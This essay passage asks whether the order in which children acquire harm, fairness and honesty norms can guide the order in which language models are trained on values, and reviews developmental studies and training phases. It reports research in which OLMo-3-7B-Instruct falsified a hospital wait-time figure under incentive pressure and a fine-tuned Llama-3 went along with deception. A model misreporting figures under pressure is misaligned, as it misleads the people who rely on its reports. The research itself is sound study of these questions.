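# Childhood moral development as evidence about the order in which AI models acquire values

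## The argument from childhood to model training

Moral development is the process by which children come to understand and follow norms, which are rules about how people ought to act, such as "do not hit" or "share equally". Children come to respect different norms at different ages, and some researchers think that developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, could learn from this. These researchers suggest that a model, like a child, should be introduced to values early and in a sensible order. A value in a model is a stable tendency to favour one kind of outcome or conduct across situations, including those absent from its training.

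Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) turned this suggestion into a concrete proposal in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, an essay in the February 2026 issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They object that developers build a model's capabilities first and add values afterwards. They say this order arose because early models were so weak that developers urgently needed to make them more capable, and began worrying about values only later. In their view, the resulting values are superficial, and a clever prompt or a little further training can remove them.

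"Model raising" would instead rewrite the training text so that the model learns values together with knowledge from the start of training. The rewritten text would have a single first-person narrator, recount facts as that narrator's experience, and include scripted conversations with teachers, peers and family. It would also progress from basic to complex material. In an example from Aydin and colleagues, the model would first read simple definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption and their consequences, then hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They compare this to a child who learns to count before studying advanced mathematics.

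The essay offers this as an idea to consider and reports no experiment. In a footnote, it acknowledges the danger of treating a model as if it were a person, but argues that humans are the only examples anyone has of aligning a general intelligence. That is true, but they show only that some way of doing this works, not which parts of it are responsible. Childhood involves a body, parents, punishment and years of play with other children, as well as an order of lessons, so the human example alone doesn't show how much the order matters.

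Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers might build a child-like machine and educate it. They add that model raising leaves open how anyone could check the values it conveys. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has recommended looking to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers for help with aligning AI. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), three of whom co-wrote the essay, have since trained models with value-laden text from the first token.

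### How a language model is trained

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Each adjustment starts from the parameters produced by all the earlier ones, which is why the order of the text could matter. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and each starting from the parameters the previous phase produced.

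Pretraining is the first and by far the longest phase. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely text from the web and other crawled sources. Developers usually shuffle this text at random, so a model may see an essay on medical confidentiality before a definition of honesty, or both in the same batch. Controlling the order of data in this phase therefore means replacing the shuffle with a curriculum, a deliberate order of training data.

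A model can learn some things before others even when its training data is shuffled. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examined when a model learned different kinds of token from a mixture of all kinds of text. The model learned general language first, then reasoning-heavy text, and code last. It learned tokens that depend on a long stretch of preceding text later than tokens that do not. The order in which a model learns is easy to confuse with the order of its data, and much of the argument from childhood depends on distinguishing them.

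Midtraining is a shorter phase near or after the end of pretraining. The model still predicts text, but on selected or synthetic documents. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and was followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens of training on long documents. Order here means the choice of which data to save for late in training. Developers also lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, as training nears its end. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), they commonly introduce high-quality data just when the rate is falling fast. Moving a document from early to late training therefore changes both its position and the learning rate applied to it, and an experiment on order has to separate the two effects. Midtraining can teach values as well as skills. In *Model Spec Midtraining*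 (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues used it to train models on synthetic documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, narrower dataset.) Olmo 3 then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Order in this phase means both the sequence of methods and the sequence of examples within each. Most deliberate teaching of values has happened in this phase. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes combining documents about the company's written constitution for its model, conversations that show good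 answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied environments.

Post-training uses far less text than the training before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training for Olmo 3, about 0.7% of all its training text, and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, another open model, about 0.3%. These percentages make the complaint that post-training is a thin coating easy to understand, but they don't settle it, because post-training may have more effect per token than earlier training.

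### What "order" can mean

The proposal and the evidence from childhood both speak of order, but the word covers three different things:

- **Timing:** whether a model meets values before, alongside or after its general capabilities.
- **Difficulty:** whether easy lessons come before hard ones.
- **Sequence:** whether one value comes before another, for instance harm before fairness and fairness before honesty.

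Aydin and colleagues' proposal concerns timing and difficulty. Their example moves from definitions through cases to dilemmas and stays close to a single value, honesty. They never put one value before another. Yet the findings about the ages at which children stop hitting, start sharing and give up lying concern the order in which values are acquired. The best-known evidence from childhood therefore bears on a question that the proposal does not raise and that results about timing or difficulty would not answer.

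The comparison with counting applies to differences in difficulty, and it is persuasive because advanced mathematics relies on counting. Resolving a dilemma in medical ethics may similarly rely on a definition of honesty, but it is much less obvious that understanding fairness relies on a grasp of harm.

Timing and difficulty also conflict slightly. The essay grants that basic language ability has to come first. A model that cannot yet predict grammar will probably learn little from a definition of honesty beyond which words tend to follow which, so "from the first token" describes the data better than what the model learns from it.

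A training method can also borrow a theory of moral development without following its order. Endo's *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026) used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment to universal ethical principles. On the strong reading of "stage," the stages must come in a fixed order. Endo instead fine-tuned models directly on Stage 6 answers to 50 dilemmas, then used DPO to make them prefer those answers to their own earlier ones. This tests whether Stage 6 is a good target, but not whether models need to go through the earlier stages first.

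### Recognition, judgement and conduct

Saying that a child or a model "has acquired" a norm is ambiguous without stating how this was measured. Three measures matter here: recognition (noticing a violation), judgement (calling it wrong), and conduct (following the norm oneself when that means giving something up).

Children can expect and endorse equal sharing years before they practise it. *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* summarises earlier work in which infants in their second year, and in some studies at about 12 months, already expected a person to divide things equally. From about age 3, children say that one should share equally, but they don't do so themselves until about 7 or 8.

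Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, measured the last two steps side by side. They gave 102 children at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. Some children could put any number of stickers in an envelope for another child, and the others said how many they ought to share. The averages were as follows.

| Age | Should share | Did share |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
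| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 1.71 |

What children say they should give barely changes with age, but the amount they give more than triples. In a second study, Smith and colleagues asked other children to predict how much they would give, and the younger ones correctly predicted that they would keep more than half. The groups were small (only 11 of the 3–4-year-olds made a real sharing choice), but the gap between what children that age say and do is large. Fairness therefore appears at age 1, 3 or 7, depending on the measure. Comparing the age at which children recognize one norm with the age at which they follow another can produce almost any order.

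Tests of models need the same care. Researchers can test recognition with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a distinction from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Testing judgement and conduct requires different questions about the same case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) contrasts "Is it right to report?" with "Do you report?" The second question still elicits only a stated intention. A stricter test makes the model choose an action and puts some pressure on the choice, because a model, unlike a child sharing stickers, has no possessions to lose.

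Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, built such a test. In one scenario Dana, who works in a hospital office, must report the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked as an observer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when placed in Dana's position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, the model acted against its own judgement about one time in five. The format may explain part of this gap, because the model reasoned before judging but had to act with a single letter. Its choices moved back towards its judgement when it reasoned about the stakes first. But the gap was smaller in matched scenarios that used the same format without the pressure.

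The gap also depends on how developers train the model after pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson compared two assistants built on the same pretrained Llama-3.1 parameters. The test detected a gap in the assistant with Meta's post-training but not in the one with the Allen Institute's. Endo's results also suggest that post-training matters. After fine-tuning, the larger Llama-3 model reasoned at an average of Stage 5.6, yet it went along with deception in 87.5% of 40 prompts that invited it. For GPT-4o, tested in Japanese, the rate fell from 62.5% to 12.5% after fine-tuning. Endo trained the Llama models with a lighter method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters, so the difference may be due to the method as much as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. An order of acquisition based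 on models' statements about right and wrong could therefore be a poor guide to the order in which they begin to behave well.

### Two uses of childhood evidence, and four premises

Developers could use evidence about children to predict which values a model will acquire first in ordinary training, or to decide which values to teach first. A good prediction would help them choose which values to test for at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. But the evidence could be useful for one purpose and not the other. For instance, if models acquire values in the childhood order however developers arrange the training text, the prediction would be right but advice on what to teach first would be useless. The advice could still be right if the prediction is wrong, since a model trained on shuffled text might learn its values in a bad order and benefit from a better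 one.

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. **Regularity.** Children acquire norms in a regular order.
2. **Dependence.** The order exists because later norms depend on earlier ones, and not only because children get older.
3. **Shared causes.** Language models share the causes that produce the order in children.
4. **Lasting effect.** The order of training data affects the values that a model ends up with.

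Predicting the order in which a model acquires values requires regularity and shared causes, but not dependence. For example, children might learn about hitting before fair division only because adults talk about hitting more. If written text has the same imbalance, a model might learn the two norms in the same order, even though neither depends on the other. The fourth premise is also unnecessary, because the prediction is about ordinary training on shuffled data.

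The prescription needs all four premises. If dependence is false, and young children share badly only because some general ability matures late, then teaching fairness first would do a model no harm, and the childhood order would offer developers no guidance. The third premise must also hold in a stronger form, in which the particular dependence that operates in children also operates in models. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the prescription's chances at about 24% and the prediction's at 49%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much more the prescription assumes.

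Lasting effect, unlike the other three, can be tested without studying children. Researchers can train a model twice on the same text in different orders and compare the resulting values. A difference would show that order matters, but not whether the childhood order is the right one to use.

A striking resemblance between children and models would not prove that their development has shared causes, though this is the premise it could most easily seem to prove. Suppose someone tested a model's checkpoints and found harm, fairness and honesty emerging in the same order as in children. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that such a match is only a correlation, because models and children differ in how much they take in, through which senses and in what order, and two learners can follow similar curves for different reasons. Stronger evidence would come from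 changing the training data, its order or the model's architecture, and seeing whether the order of acquisition shifts as it should if the supposed cause is real.

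## Harm, fairness and honesty: what children do at which age

The premise of regularity is a claim about ages, so we need the ages before we can judge whether they form a fixed order. Psychologists can't use one method throughout childhood. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers watch which of two puppets a baby reaches for, or how long it looks at an event, on the theory that babies look longer at what they did not expect. From about 3, children can protest, tell an adult, or rate an act as good or bad. To measure conduct, researchers use games in which following the norm means giving something up. Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) pieced together a timeline from this literature in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*. They warn that an infant's look or reach is a very different measure from an older child's explicit judgement,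 and that the two demand different levels of mental sophistication.

### Harm

The case for a moral sense in infancy began with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). In the study, 6- and 10-month-olds watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill, sometimes pushed up by a helper and sometimes pushed back down by a hinderer. When an experimenter then offered the infants both characters, all 12 of the younger infants and 14 of the 16 older ones reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, which suggests that they both liked helping and disliked hindering. But blocking a climber is a mild kind of harm, and reaching for a puppet doesn't show that an infant judges anything to be wrong, so the result is evidence of recognition at most.

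Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced after it reached the top, and infants may like any character associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with new versions of the show that set bouncing against a social cue, the climber's gaze. Hamlin concluded that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal.

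Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice and failed to replicate a related result, in which 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen the helper of a puppet struggling to open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin before showing animated films of the hill to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and 16 of the infants reached for the helper.

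The largest test is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), the fourth project of ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. Lucca and colleagues ran the hill show in 37 laboratories and analysed the choices of 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Some infants saw the characters push a lifeless object instead of the climber. Of those who saw the climber, about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

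*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) has since reported a preference for helpers using a different show, played to infants over video calls. A bear drops its ball, and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. When both rabbits then appeared together, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the one that had returned the ball, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6. But the preference was fragile. In a second experiment, one of the rabbits acted out of character on the last of its five turns, and infants spent only 54% of their looking time on the more helpful rabbit, which is too close to half to rule out chance. In a third, where the odd act came first, infants showed no preference.

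The new study tested only 24 infants, compared with several hundred in the ManyBabies study, and Hamlin took part in both the new study and the original one. Woo and colleagues point out that meta-analyses find an overall preference even when they include failed replications, but the main one dates from 2018 and cannot include the ManyBabies result. The two findings can still both be true, because the shows differed, looking is easier for a baby than reaching, and the infants in the new study were older than any in the ManyBabies study. Six months now looks too early for infants to recognize harm, and eleven months is easier to defend for simple cases in which nobody acts out of character.

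During the second year children begin to act on such preferences. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) reports that infants hand people out-of-reach objects by 14 months. It also describes a pupil-size study suggesting that 2-year-olds want to see a person in need get help, whether or not they give it themselves. *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* mentions earlier work in which 19-month-olds took treats away from characters that had behaved badly. These children care how others fare, but these studies don't show that they think anyone has broken a rule.

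Better evidence of judgement comes at age 3. In *Three-year-old children intervene in third-party moral transgressions*, Vaish, Missana and Tomasello (2011) had 32 children make pictures and clay figures alongside two puppets. One puppet then left. For half the children, the remaining puppet said it didn't like the absent puppet's work, destroyed it and threw the pieces in a bin. For the other half, it did the same to a blank sheet of paper or a spare ball of clay.

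Of the 16 children who saw the puppet destroy the other's work, 12 protested, compared with 4 of the 16 who saw it destroy spare material. Some protests were only hints or commands, but four children, all in the first group, appealed to a norm. When the victim came back, 7 children in the first group told it who was responsible and 7 did something kind for it. No child in the comparison group did either. The comparison shows that these 3-year-olds mostly weren't objecting to tearing and smashing as such. The kind acts suggest concern for the owner, whereas protest alone could have expressed a general rule about other people's things.

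Vaish and colleagues also tried the procedure with 2-year-olds, ten in each group, and saw no protest, tattling or comforting. Some children said "Broken", but equally often in both groups. Twenty children are too few to prove that 2-year-olds lack a norm against harm, and a 2-year-old may disapprove without having the words to say so. Still, the result counts against the claim that children hold other people to such a norm before their second birthday.

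Three-year-olds also care about putting harm right. The Max Planck Society's *Three-year-olds help victims of injustice* describes an experiment in which one puppet took things from another and children could intervene. Given several options, 3-year-olds preferred returning the item to its owner over just removing it from the taker. In interviews, preschoolers treat hitting as a different sort of offence from wearing pyjamas to school. They say that hitting is more serious, deserves more punishment, and would be wrong whatever an authority demanded, according to research summarised in *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* (Fedra and Schmidt, 2018).

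A child who condemns harm may still judge it differently from an adult. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children about a well-meaning child who accidentally broke 15 cups and an ill-meaning child who accidentally broke one. According to Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, children of 6 and 7 thought the first child naughtier, while older children chose the second. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew put the change in Piaget's work at about age 10. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, place it earlier, with children relying increasingly on intent between 4 and 8. Cushman and colleagues explain that "intent" here includes what a person foresaw as well as what they wanted, and that a judgement by outcome also considers whether the person caused the result.

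Children judge by intention at even younger ages when the task is simpler. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, children watched puppets act out their intentions live instead of hearing a story, then said which puppet was nicer and which should be punished. When a puppet that meant well failed and one that meant badly ended up helping, 4-year-olds judged by intention, while 3-year-olds did not tell the two apart. Their judgements became more consistent when the ill-meaning puppet made three attempts to get in the way instead of one. Fedra and Schmidt describe another experiment, in which a character throws away a bag without knowing that it holds someone's cupcake. Children began to make allowance for the mistake between about 3½ and 5½. Researchers have thus dated the same change to anywhere from age 3 to 10, depending heavily on how much a child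 has to keep in mind and how plainly the task shows the intention.

When children themselves begin to refrain from harm is harder to state, because researchers cannot ethically tempt a child to hurt someone. Parents' reports gathered over many years by the psychologist Richard Tremblay and others suggest that hitting, biting and pushing are most common at about 2 or 3 and then decline gradually. On these reports, hitting is near its peak at the age when most children in the puppet study protested at harm.

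It is easier to date when children begin to intervene on someone else's behalf, which they may do to their own disadvantage. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, preschoolers saw a real adult do wrong. Even the youngest, at 41 months, asked the adult to explain the behavior and later reported it. But a child who enforces a norm on an adult may not obey it when angry with a younger brother.

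### Fairness

In most studies of fairness in infants, a character hands out strawberries or coloured disks to two others, either equally or unequally, and researchers time how long the baby looks. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) review the results in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*. Infants generally look longer at unequal divisions, and when they can choose between distributors, they tend to choose the fair one.

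An infant might look longer at the unequal division just because it is lopsided, and the better studies test for this. Some experimenters lifted a screen to reveal that two characters already had unequal amounts, with nobody having handed anything out. Infants did not look longer. Other experimenters replaced the recipients with objects or puppets that never moved or spoke, and infants showed no preference for whoever had produced the symmetrical arrangement. Infants seem to respond to how one agent treats others.

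Infants also take some account of what a distributor was trying to do. In one study that Surian and colleagues describe, two distributors each gave a strawberry to one character, then tried and failed to deliver a second. One tried to give it to the same character, and the other tried to give it to a different character. Ten-month-olds looked longer when a third party approached the distributor who had tried to favour a single recipient, as if they had expected it to prefer the one who had tried to give to both. In another study, 10-month-olds looked longer when someone rewarded an unfair distributor, but only if that person had seen the unfair division.

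The age at which infants respond to fairness varies with the procedure. Ramezani and colleagues cite experiments that compared infants at 6, 9, 12 and 15 months and found that the expectation of equal division emerged at about 9 months. Other work puts this expectation at 12 months or later. In a counterpart to the study of failed attempts, 4-month-olds also favoured the distributor that tried to be fair. Most of the findings fall between 9 and 12 months. But these studies use the same looking and reaching measures as the helper experiments, so the ManyBabies result is a reason for caution here too.

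Even if the ages are right, expecting a division to be fair is different from thinking it ought to be. A child can expect dinner at six without believing that a late dinner is wrong. Surian and colleagues accept this distinction and offer tentative evidence that infants sense an obligation. In one experiment, 15-month-olds saw a fair and an unfair distributor side by side while a voice expressed praise. They looked longer at the unfair one, as though the praise did not fit. When the voice scolded, they did not look reliably longer at either one.

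From about age 3, children say that people should share equally and hold others to it, but at first they do not consider unfairness very serious. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 62 American 4-year-olds to rate short scenes on a scale from 1, "very, very bad", to 9, "very, very nice". Some scenes showed hitting, pushing, hair-pulling or tearing up a picture. Others showed a child taking more chalk than another child, or breaking a convention by wearing pyjamas to school. The children rated the harms as clearly worse than the unfair divisions, which they rated about as bad as the breaches of convention.

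Half of the children first heard that both characters had worked equally hard to bring the chalk outside. Yucel and colleagues expected these children to rate unequal sharing as worse, since it deprived one character of an earned share, but the two groups' ratings did not differ. In earlier research, children's ratings changed when researchers spelled out the harm that unfairness did. Perhaps 4-year-olds immediately see the harm in a slap but need an adult to point out the harm in giving someone less than a fair share of chalk.

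The ratings change with age. In an earlier study that Yucel and colleagues tried to replicate, 6- and 8-year-olds rated unfairness as worse than breaking a convention but less bad than hitting. When asked to sort the scenes, most 6-year-olds grouped unfairness with the harms, while the 4-year-olds and, surprisingly, the 8-year-olds showed no consistent pattern. Anyone who defines the fairness norm as a belief that unequal division is morally wrong, not merely against the rules, could reasonably date it to age 6 instead of 3.

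Children also become more selective about what they consider unfair. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* (Tietz, Warneken and Grueneisen, 2025) cites a study in which 3- and 4-year-olds disliked anyone who kept things for themselves. By 5 or 6, children condemned a person for not sharing only if the other person had shared first.

Fair conduct comes later still. Smith and colleagues' sticker experiment put equal sharing at about 7 or 8. *Egalitarianism in young children* (Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach, 2008) had found a similar delay among 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8. In the choice that required the most sacrifice, a child could keep two sweets or give one to an anonymous classmate. Fewer than one in ten of the 3- and 4-year-olds gave a sweet away, compared with just under half of the 7- and 8-year-olds. The older children in Smith's study look more generous partly because they could give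 any number of their four stickers, while the Swiss children could give only one of their two sweets or none. An average close to an equal split can include many children who gave less than half.

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues sat 866 pairs of children, aged 4 to 15, at a device holding a portion of sweets for each child. One child in each pair decided whether both would receive their portions or neither would. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies had begun to refuse divisions that gave them the smaller portion. Only older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also refused divisions that gave them the *larger* portion.

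The first kind of refusal could be envy, since a child who turns down one sweet to stop another child getting four protects only their own pride. In the second kind, the child gives up more sweets and nobody benefits, so it comes closest to following a norm for its own sake. By that measure, fairness appears after age 7 or 8, if at all.

Children demand fairness from others before they practise it. *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* notes that by 6, children will give up some of their own resources to punish someone who has shared unfairly, a year or two before most of them divide stickers equally. A 6-year-old may therefore be willing to give something up to punish a greedy child, but not to share equally themselves.

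### Honesty

Recognizing a lie involves both noticing that a statement is false and seeing that the speaker knows better. In Fedra and Schmidt's review, infants are already sensitive to whether a speaker names an object correctly. At 2, children reject false statements without prompting, for example that Peter is eating cake when he is eating a carrot. At 3, they can tell people who say correct things from people who say wrong ones. These abilities involve noticing errors. Children come to understand lying and deceiving as wrong somewhere between 3 and 5.

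Fedra and Schmidt tested how children judge statements that are false but deceive nobody. In front of 24 children aged about 5, a toy elephant pointed to an object and misnamed it, for example calling a spoon a cat. An experimenter had warned that any mistake would make an owl lose its beloved gems in one version, and would send a ball of paper into a box in the other. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), children rated the false statement 3.29 on average when it would harm the owl and 2.54 when it would harm nobody. In a second experiment, every false statement led to harm, and children judged it more severely if the speaker had intended the harm.

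These children were judging words by their effects on someone else, much as they would judge a push. A 5-year-old's disapproval of a false statement can therefore come partly from the norm against harm. To find out when a separate norm of honesty appears, researchers have to use harmless lies, or at least compare them with harmful ones.

Most research on conduct uses the temptation resistance task. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* describes how a researcher tells a child not to look at a hidden toy, leaves the room or turns away, and later asks, "Did you peek?" Children who have peeked can either admit it or say no, so the task produces real lies that nobody asked them to tell. It tests honesty only in children who peek, because the others have nothing to confess.

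In *Emergence of lying in very young children* (2013), Evans and Lee gave the task to 65 children aged 2 and 3, and 80% of them peeked at the toy. Most of the 2-year-olds who had peeked admitted it, and denials became more common with age. Most of the children who denied peeking gave themselves away by naming the toy when the researcher asked what it was. Tietz and colleagues summarise similar work by Talwar and Lee, in which most 3-year-olds peeked and then confessed, while older children were better at covering up.

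Other studies also find that lying becomes more common with age. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* dates the first lies to about 2½ and reports an increase during the preschool years. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior and cognition of Chinese 4- to 5-year-old children* draws on earlier research in which 3-year-olds almost never lied and 6-year-olds almost always did. The ages still differ by perhaps a year between tasks. A child asked about peeking only has to say no, and some children manage this well before they succeed in tasks that require more elaborate deception.

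Honesty therefore develops in the opposite direction from fairness on this measure, since children share more as they grow older but also lie more. The most truthful children tested are 2-year-olds, but their confessions are weak evidence that they hold a norm of honesty. Following a rule against one's own interest requires being able to break it, and a 2-year-old who confesses may be unable to lie, because lying requires some grasp of what other people believe. A confession is much better evidence at 5 or 6, when most children can lie fluently.

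By then children do respond to the norm, at least when reminded of it. Tietz and colleagues list several such results. Five-year-olds cheated less after hearing that they had a reputation as a good kid, and from the age of 5, children who had promised not to peek were less likely to peek. Children of 3 and 5 behaved more honestly when an experimenter presented honesty as what their peers did or approved of. In another study, children of 3 to 6 secretly thought of a number and won a prize if a die matched it, so only they could know whether it had. They cheated to win prizes for themselves and also for a child in a poor village.

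That last result is hard to interpret, because an older child who lies may have lost interest in honesty or may have learned when other norms outweigh it. This difficulty barely arises with hitting, but many people think that some lies are kind, and children come to agree. In a study that Tietz and colleagues cite, 6- to 12-year-olds judged a child who lied to improve a peer's reputation to be more moral than one who damaged it by telling the truth.

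Tietz and colleagues tested this conflict. They first asked 48 German children between 5 and 8 about a character who could win a sticker for another player by peeking during a guessing game. In half of the stories, that player had earlier shared a sticker with the character. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad), children rated peeking 4.48 on average and following the rules 1.23. Whether the character owed the other player a favour made no reliable difference. Five children advised peeking in one of their two stories, and none advised it in both.

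In the second study, 184 other children of the same ages played the game themselves. An animal figure stood behind a barrier, and the child had three guesses at which of five animals it was. One correct guess won a sticker for the child, and two won a sticker for the child's adult partner as well. The experimenter made sure that one of the first two guesses was right and the other wrong, then left the child alone for a minute before the third, with a hidden camera running. If a child who had not peeked guessed correctly, the experimenter secretly swapped the animal, so the partner could win only if the child cheated.

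For half of the children, the partner had earlier given up one of her own stickers, a kind the child especially liked. These children cheated for her significantly more often than the other children in all three rounds. They cheated most in the last round, after hearing that it was the last, which suggests that they were repaying a debt rather than trying to get another sticker. Every child had heard the experimenter say that peeking was cheating, so they did not cheat out of ignorance of the rule.

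In a second game, children reported the rolls of a die that only they could see, so they could lie about the result. An honest child would report one win in three rolls on average. When the winnings went to the partner, children reported 1.27 wins in three rolls if she had shared and 1.04 if she had not. When children kept the winnings themselves, they reported 1.62 and 1.49 respectively. If every excess win was a misreported loss, children lied about a quarter to a third of their losing rolls when they themselves would benefit. That is a lot of cheating for an age group that condemns it almost unanimously, though the children would still have reported most of their losses truthfully.

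The gap that Smith and colleagues found between judgement and conduct with stickers mostly closes by age 7 or 8. Cheating to return a favour, by contrast, tended to increase with age, and the favour made the most difference among 7- and 8-year-olds. The trend with age was not statistically significant within single rounds, so it deserves less weight than the effect of the favour. The judgements also came from different children, who gave their answers to an adult and may have wanted to look good. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that children stay honest by age 8 when honesty requires a sacrifice.

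Tietz and colleagues describe an experiment on bribery in which children judged a drawing contest and contestants offered them gifts in return for being picked as the winner. Most of the children refused. The bribes came with an explicit condition, unlike the favour in the guessing game, which may be why children saw the bribes as corrupt but the favour as good manners.

### How the order depends on the measure

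The table gives approximate ages for the three norms on each measure. The ages come from different studies, mostly with small samples from wealthy countries.

| Norm | Recognition | Judgement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | About 11 months; earlier ages are in doubt | 3; intention counts for more between 4 and 8 | Defending others from 3; hitting declines gradually after 2 or 3 |
| Fairness | 9–12 months; 4 months in one study | 3; worse than breaking a convention from 6 | Sharing equally at 7–8; refusing the larger share later, in some societies |
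| Honesty | 2, for false statements; later for lies | 3–5 | Confessing at 2; lying from 2½; still cheating at 5–8 |

In the table's recognition column, harm and fairness appear close together, near the first birthday, and honesty appears at least a year later. Whether harm or fairness comes first depends on which infant studies one trusts. Fairness comes first if one accepts the finding with 4-month-olds but discounts the helper experiments.

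Children begin to condemn hitting, unequal shares and lies within a year or two of each other, so their judgements hardly separate the norms by age. At 4, 6 and 8, they judge harm to be worse than unfairness, and this is the firmest difference between any two norms in the table. But a child could learn two rules on the same day and care far more about one of them, so this difference in severity doesn't establish which norm children acquire first.

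The order in which harm, fairness and honesty appear in children's conduct depends on what counts as honest. If a 2-year-old's confession counts, honesty comes first, defending others from harm second and equal sharing last. Honesty moves to the end if the child must resist a lie that they are able to tell and would benefit from, because 8-year-olds still fail such tests fairly often.

Ramezani and colleagues searched about a million recorded utterances by English-speaking children aged 1 to 6 and their caregivers. Words for care, harm and fairness generally appeared earlier and more often than words for authority, loyalty and purity, and words for care and harm were by far the most frequent. This fits the idea that harm comes first, but the method cannot show when honesty appears, because it sorts words by a theory of five moral foundations, none of which is honesty. In the paper's examples,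 a child's "I'm not cheating" is classed under fairness, and an adult's question about whether a child is being honest is classed under loyalty.

Summaries of the field often overlook how the ages they report were measured. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, a study of how 535 adults regard different norms, Deutchman and Yang (2026) write that harm norms emerge in the first two years of life and fairness norms at least three years later, at around 5 or 6. But in infant experiments, children already expect fair division near their first birthday, within months of the age at which the best current evidence suggests they recognize harm.

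Both statements have evidence behind them. An age below 2 for harm fits what infants look at and reach for. An age of 5 or 6 for fairness fits when children start to rate unfairness as worse than a breach of convention, or to give up something of their own to punish it. If the test for both norms is how infants react, the gap nearly disappears. If the test is protest and explicit judgement, children pass it for harm at about 3, because the 2-year-olds in Vaish and colleagues' study did not protest, and they begin to endorse equal sharing at about the same age. Harm still comes some years earlier if the test is whether children treat a violation as a serious moral wrong, since they rate hitting that way by 4 and unfairness only from about 6.

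## Whether the order in children is fixed

A stage theory of morality claims that each stage builds on the one before, so even exact ages would not show that the order is fixed in the sense that matters here. Milk teeth, for example, come through in a fairly regular sequence, incisors before molars, but molars don't grow out of incisors. Piaget set out conditions that a true stage has to meet, and Kohlberg tried to show that moral reasoning meets them all. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) lists five. Stages differ in kind, and each is a general way of thinking that a person applies to many different problems. People go through them in the same order and never skip one. Each stage keeps the insights of the stage before and fits them into a broader framework. The sequence is the same in every culture.

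Kohlberg claimed that people who advance through the stages do so in order, without skipping any, but he did not claim that everyone reaches the highest stage. This is the strictest form of the premise of regularity, and the idea that each stage builds on the last is a version of dependence.

### Kohlberg's stages and the Heinz dilemma

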